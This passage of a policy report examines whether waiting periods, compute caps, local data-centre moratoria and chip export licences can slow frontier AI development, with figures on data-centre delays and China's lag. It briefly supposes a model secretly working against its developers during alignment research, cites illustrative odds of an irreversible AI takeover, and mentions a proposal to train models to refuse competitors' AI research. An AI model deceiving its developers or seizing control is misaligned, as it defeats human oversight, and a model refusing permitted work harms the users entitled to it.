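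A fixed wait is also safer than a system of approvals because it requires fewer judgments from officials. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases, training runs and internal uses, under a well-defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. The AI Futures Project supports giving the government this power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so weak. It also warns that a hostile government could use risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes. A waiting period or compute cap that applies equally to every frontier company gives a government less opportunity to single one out.

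Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could defeat the purpose of a waiting period if a judge suspended the rule during the case. If the suspension began in January 2027 and the judge took a year to decide that the rule was lawful, the AI Futures Project's median date for the automation of white-collar work would have passed before the ruling. Slow litigation prolonged a delay in US wind power because the projects stood still until the court ruled, whereas AI development would continue while the rule was suspended.

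Lawsuits over harm that AI has already caused also give companies reason to be cautious. Amodei, quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from liability and that states should remain free to go further than federal law in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. With that freedom, a state could require a longer wait than Congress does, though companies would probably challenge that in court as well.

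### Are a few months enough to make AI safer?

Short delays leave time for modest tasks that don't depend on solving alignment. In Anthropic's six weeks, engineers can tighten access to model weights, so a model that arrives after they finish is harder to steal. A 14-day wait gives safety researchers a chance to test a new model before it begins to influence the next one.

Reducing the remaining risk is harder. Mowshowitz doubts that careful operations and moderate caution are enough, and Lifland doesn't believe that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence. Larsen and Dean say the year gained from their compute cap would probably not be enough on its own to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to set up a longer-lasting arrangement, such as an international agreement.

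A delay can still be valuable if it only reduces the risk. In an example with illustrative numbers from the AI Futures Project, development at full speed brings a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation that slows American companies but keeps them ahead of China reduces this to about 40 percent. The reduction comes from stricter precautions as well as extra time.

The timing of a delay may matter as much as its length. The AI Futures Project would rather gain an extra month late in AI development than early, when models are more dangerous but can also help with alignment research. Four months from a waiting period could therefore be worth more than four months from a compute cap. This depends on whether researchers can trust the models helping them, since help from a model that is secretly working against its developers could make things worse.

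*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) suggests, using an economic model, that delay may contribute less than the research done alongside it. Gan compares two ways to give safety research more computing power: taking it only from customers, which leaves the development of new capabilities on schedule, or also taking some from capabilities research, which slows it. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, taking computing power only from customers and using more of it early cuts the chance to 51 percent. If it is 25 percent, the same approach cuts it to 14 percent. In both cases, the best rule Gan tested that also slows capabilities research lowers the chance further by at most one percentage point.

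The result depends on more computing power producing useful safety research, and Lifland doubts that this can happen quickly. Gan also limits how long the regulator may delay any capability, so the model cannot predict the effect of a pause of many years. For short delays, though, the result suggests a gap in the waiting periods now proposed, which would stop a company from using its newest model to build the next one but would not require it to devote more of its computing power to safety. The AI Futures Project's proposal would require this, starting with a trial of around 5 percent and eventually reserving about 25 percent for published safety research.

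## Would frontier AI development move elsewhere?

A US waiting period or compute cap would bind only developers in the United States, and a company's own rule binds only that company. How much either delays AI worldwide depends on who else could do the work. The most direct evidence so far comes from data centres, the buildings full of chips where companies train and run AI models, because hundreds of American communities have tried to stop them.

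### Local pauses on data centres

By 7 October 2026, nearly 500 US towns, cities and counties had paused or banned data centres, according to ABC 10 News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Other counts are much lower. S&P Global cites a July report by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, that found 54 local moratoria. The dashboard behind Interconnected's *Fear of AI Bubble Could Pop the Bubble* had reached 183 by August, up from 55 in April. Growth like this explains some of the difference between the counts, but they probably also use different criteria for what to include.

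Most of these measures are pauses while officials write standards, not outright bans (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Montgomery County in Maryland, for example, has placed an 18-month pause on permits for data centres that use 25 megawatts or more while it works on permanent rules.

The local pauses have held up very little data centre construction. The best-known estimate is that they will probably delay three projects totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while 38 gigawatts should open in 2027. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.) Tom's Hardware reported this estimate in October in *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, but it comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data centre construction. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) restates an earlier SemiAnalysis estimate,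 published in September, that 1.5 of the roughly 20 gigawatts planned in places with local restrictions faced delay.

Maya Barkin, the SemiAnalysis analyst who did the count, checked the projects one at a time. A moratorium delays a project only if it covers the site, blocks a permit the developer still needs, and lasts beyond the date when the developer needs that permit. For most projects, at least one of these conditions did not hold. Some were already protected from the new rules, and others would not need the permit until the moratorium had expired.

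The delayed 2.3 gigawatts are about 6 percent of the capacity due in 2027. By the equation Tadepalli quotes, 6 percent less computing power would slow software progress by a little under 3 percent. The true effect should be smaller, because the new data centres add to those already running and many will serve customers rather than researchers.

### Why other counts are higher

The research firm Data Center Watch found that at least 75 data center projects, together worth more than $130 billion, were delayed or cancelled in the first three months of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same period, and Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports groups in 49 states.

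This does not contradict SemiAnalysis. Data Center Watch tracks projects that met opposition, whether or not the community had a moratorium, and opposition is seldom the only reason a project stalls. A count of cancelled projects also overstates the lost capacity if a developer who gives up in one county builds in the next one.

A third claim, that half of the data centres due in 2026 will be late or cancelled, mostly concerns other problems. In February 2026 the data firm Sightline Climate estimated that up to half of the world's projects due that year could be late. *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) lists power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and local opposition among the causes. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traces the American version to a Bloomberg article about dependence on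 Chinese electrical parts, which other outlets exaggerated within days.

| Count | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, September 2026 | Capacity in areas with local restrictions that faces delay | 1.5 of about 20 GW |
| SemiAnalysis, October 2026 | The same | 2.3 of about 21 GW |
| Data Center Watch, early 2026 | Opposed projects delayed or cancelled in three months | At least 75 |
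| Sightline Climate, February 2026 | Projects worldwide that could be late for any reason | Up to half of those due in 2026 |

SemiAnalysis's count is the most relevant to procedural delay because it measures whether specific rules delay specific buildings. But the firm sells its data to investors and has publicly defended a forecast of very fast growth, so it has some interest in finding few delays. Its count also leaves out Texas, where the state itself has stopped issuing permits.

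### New York and Texas stop issuing permits

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first statewide pause on permits for large data centres on 14 July 2026. Her order stops the state's environmental department from issuing discretionary permits for data centres able to use 50 megawatts or more until another department has studied the industry's effects on electricity, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). New York's review of fracking, which also had no deadline, lasted six years and ended in a ban.

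Not every large project needs one of these permits. The order does not affect local approvals, so its effect depends on which permits a project requires, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026) explains. Some of the proposed data centres would not have opened even without the order. Developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to New York's grid by May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), but many such requests never lead to construction. State legislators have passed a broader bill, which Hochul had not signed by 3 December, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026).

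Texas matters far more to AI because it is the largest US market for data centres. In August the state began an audit of projects waiting to connect to its grid, and on 21 September it froze environmental permits. Developers had been avoiding slow grid connections by building power plants on site, but those plants need the frozen permits.

Barkin and colleagues call a long freeze in Texas the biggest risk to their forecast. They expect the state to supply almost 30 percent of the 62 gigawatts that the United States adds in 2028, most of which developers have not started building. The grid operator was aiming to file its audit on 10 December, but filing it would not by itself reopen permitting. If Texas waits for new rules from its legislature to take effect, the freeze could last almost a year. The buildings due in 2027 are at much less risk, because about three quarters of that year's capacity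 in the top 20 states was already under construction by November.

When a data centre project moves to another state, the researchers usually stay where they are. Engineers in San Francisco can train a model in any building with enough chips and a fast connection, and *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) traces recent frontier models to sites in Texas, Indiana and Georgia. Local pauses therefore tend to relocate construction and make it more expensive. That would change if several large states paused construction at once. Legislators in Virginia, Pennsylvania and Vermont have introduced moratorium bills, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*, and Vermont's moratorium would last until 2030.

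Finishing a data centre late may not delay AI research if chips are scarcer than places to put them. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think processors and memory could become the main constraint in 2027 or 2028. If they do, permits will again be able to take somewhat longer without delaying research, and licences for chip sales will matter more than those for land use.

### How chip export licences work

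A company that wants to sell a powerful AI chip to China must apply to the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence. BIS publishes performance limits, and chips below them generally need no licence. For chips above the limits, BIS can start from a presumption of denial, which is close to a ban, or judge each sale on its merits. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so Nvidia can't avoid the rules by shipping directly from Taiwan, where the manufacturer TSMC makes its chips.

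The limits have changed often, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips to fit just under them.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences for the most powerful chips; Nvidia designs the H800 to fit under the limits |
| October 2023 | BIS lowers the limits to cover the H800; Nvidia designs the weaker H20 |
| April 2025 | The government requires a licence for the H20 too |
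| August 2025 | Nvidia agrees to pay the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China in return for licences |
| December 2025 | President Trump says he will allow sales of the H200 for a 25 percent cut |
| January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 from presumed denial to case-by-case review |

The January rule replaced a near-ban on selling the H200 to China with a procedure that sellers could pass. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they are sold, and a company may sell China no more than half as many as it sells in the United States.

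China's government then also discouraged Chinese companies from ordering Nvidia's chips, because it wants them to buy Chinese ones. In late February 2026 Nvidia reported that it had US approval to sell small numbers of H200s but had earned nothing from them, and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

### What the licences have done to Chinese developers

Export controls on chips have probably slowed Chinese developers, but nobody has measured by how much. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on chips, not money. In its December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model has less world knowledge than its leading rivals because it was trained with less computing power. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed a model after failing to train it on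 chips from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, and had gone back to Nvidia's.

Smuggling weakens the export controls on AI chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A company with all 140,000 in one place could train a frontier model, but the chips went to many buyers. Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia, and the export rules have mostly allowed this.

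China's own chips have been slower to fill the gap. A Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's total 2025 output had about 5 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's, and expected that share to fall to 2 percent by 2027. Much of the shortfall is due to separate controls that keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. The controls may hold back China's developers for now, but they have also given China a strong reason to fund its own chip industry, which may make those developers harder to restrain later.

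American developers would struggle to escape an American rule by going abroad. SemiAnalysis expects the United States to have about three quarters of the world's data centre capacity in 2027, and moving chips to some countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, requires an export licence. The government could also apply its rule to every model sold in the United States, much as the EU's AI Act covers models sold in Europe. Companies that own little can leave more easily. Manus, a Chinese start-up that built AI agents on other companies' models, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 when American limits on investment and chips made China a difficult base.

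### How far ahead is the United States?

Chinese developers are already close behind American ones, so frontier AI development in China doesn't depend on anyone moving there. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. This average is consistent with the AI Futures Project's range of four to eight months and MIRI's estimate of about six, though both rest partly on judgement.

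In October 2025 Epoch estimated that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best model of any kind by about three months on average. That is shorter than China's average lag, even though the best open-weight models now come mostly from China. The two averages cover different periods and comparisons, so one can't be subtracted from the other.

Both estimates compare released models on standard tests. If American companies hold their best models back for months, their real lead is longer. Chinese models may also do better on tests than in practice, especially if developers trained them on answers from American models.

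The table applies the net delay formula to leads of four, six and eight months. It assumes a US rule that delays American developers by 12 months, which is about the delay Larsen and Dean expect from their compute cap.

| Months China slips for each month of US delay (s) | 4-month lead | 6-month lead | 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
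| 0.75 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

With a four-month lead, the worldwide delay ranges from 4 months to the full 12, depending only on how much China copies. Copying hardly matters for the waiting periods now under discussion, because a 60-day wait would delay American superintelligence by about four months in the AI Futures Project's model, and even the shortest of these leads is about that long.

Chinese developers do copy some American work. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Training one model on another's answers in this way is called distillation, and a company that depends on it would slow down if American models stopped improving. But DeepSeek has published efficient training methods that American researchers studied closely,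 so Chinese developers would not stop altogether, and s is probably well below one.

Chip licences affect how long the United States can delay AI development before China catches up. In Gan's model, giving the follower as much computing power as the leader cuts the follower's catch-up time by more than half. A US government that allowed unlimited chip sales to China would therefore have much less time for a pause at home. Gan's figures are illustrative, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute, since a follower with more chips depends less on copying the leader.

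A badly designed waiting period could help a company's rivals. If the rule restricts only internal use, a company might release a model before its own researchers may use it to build the next one. Competitors could use the model for their own AI research immediately, unless the company had trained it to refuse such work, as Dwarkesh Patel proposes.

### When one company waits alone

Leads between American companies are shorter than the American lead over China, so a company that waits alone can quickly lose its place. Suppose Anthropic is one month ahead of a competitor that copies nothing from it. In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic would reach superintelligence 37 days late if it waited 14 days for every new AI model. The competitor would get there a week earlier, about 30 days after Anthropic would have without waiting. If Anthropic waited 60 days each time, it would arrive 126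 days late, but the worldwide delay would still be about 30 days.

The competitor would not necessarily win many customers, since Anthropic could keep selling its existing models, but it might gain researchers. California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher frustrated by a pause could be working for a nearby one within weeks.

Chips could move too. If processors are the main shortage, a competitor will buy any that one company declines, and speed up. In the formula, s would then be negative. Existing contracts limit this for now. By mid-October 2026, customers had signed just under $1 trillion in binding data centre leases that year, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. A company that paused would therefore still have to pay for its space, which it could use for safety research or rent to the competitors it hoped would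 slow down.

### Do limits on computing power still catch the right work?

Many AI rules identify dangerous models by the number of operations used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models above 10²⁶. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips needs about a month to perform 10²⁶ operations if it runs at 40 percent of its top speed. Few companies have that many chips, so the threshold looked like a good way to identify the leading developers.

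On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A licence that applied only above California's threshold would not have covered those models, although one that used the EU's lower threshold may well have.

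Like the limits in MIRI's draft treaty, these thresholds weaken as algorithms improve. Regulators could lower the threshold every year, but it would then cover more small companies and universities whose models are far from the frontier. A fixed threshold would also reward developers for finding methods that need less training, and work would move to those methods, just as Genentech built a synthetic gene to avoid the rules on natural ones.

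Kaplan added that outsiders had usually overestimated how much computing power Anthropic's models needed. A regulator would have needed the company's own records, rather than those estimates, to tell which models exceeded a computing threshold.

Chips still matter, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A cap on a company's total research computing, like Larsen and Dean's, would cover those experiments even if the final training run was small. The best argument for chip export licences is similar, since they limit everything a developer can try. A rule about individual models would work better if it also used tests of what each model can do, or covered every model from a company above a certain size.

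### How AI compares with the earlier technologies

While a company is training a frontier model, the technology is like nuclear power, because training needs enormous buildings and scarce parts that governments can find and license. The trained model is more like encryption, because it is a file of weights that a thief can copy in hours. Procedures therefore have the most effect before training ends and very little once the weights are public.

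AI also advances much faster than the other technologies did. Hoechst could wait 14 years to make insulin in Frankfurt and still find a market, but an AI company that made no progress for one year would probably fall behind developers in both the United States and China.

| | Frontier AI | Nuclear power | GM crops | Encryption | Stem cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable developers | A few US companies, with Chinese ones months behind | A few reactor makers in several countries | A few large seed companies, plus public laboratories | Hundreds of companies in dozens of countries | University laboratories in many countries |
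| Fixed sites | Data centres, but not researchers | Yes, near customers | Fields, but not laboratories | None | Laboratories, though partners abroad can share the work |
| Supply bottlenecks | Advanced chips and the machines that make them | Large reactor parts and skilled builders | Few, since seed multiplies | None | Usable cell lines and funding |
| Ease of copying | Very easy with the weights; otherwise months of work | Hard, even with the design | Easy with the seed | Very easy | Moderate, since methods are public but take skill |
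| Speed of progress | New models every few months | Decades between major designs | About ten years for a new trait | Years between major standards | Years between major advances |
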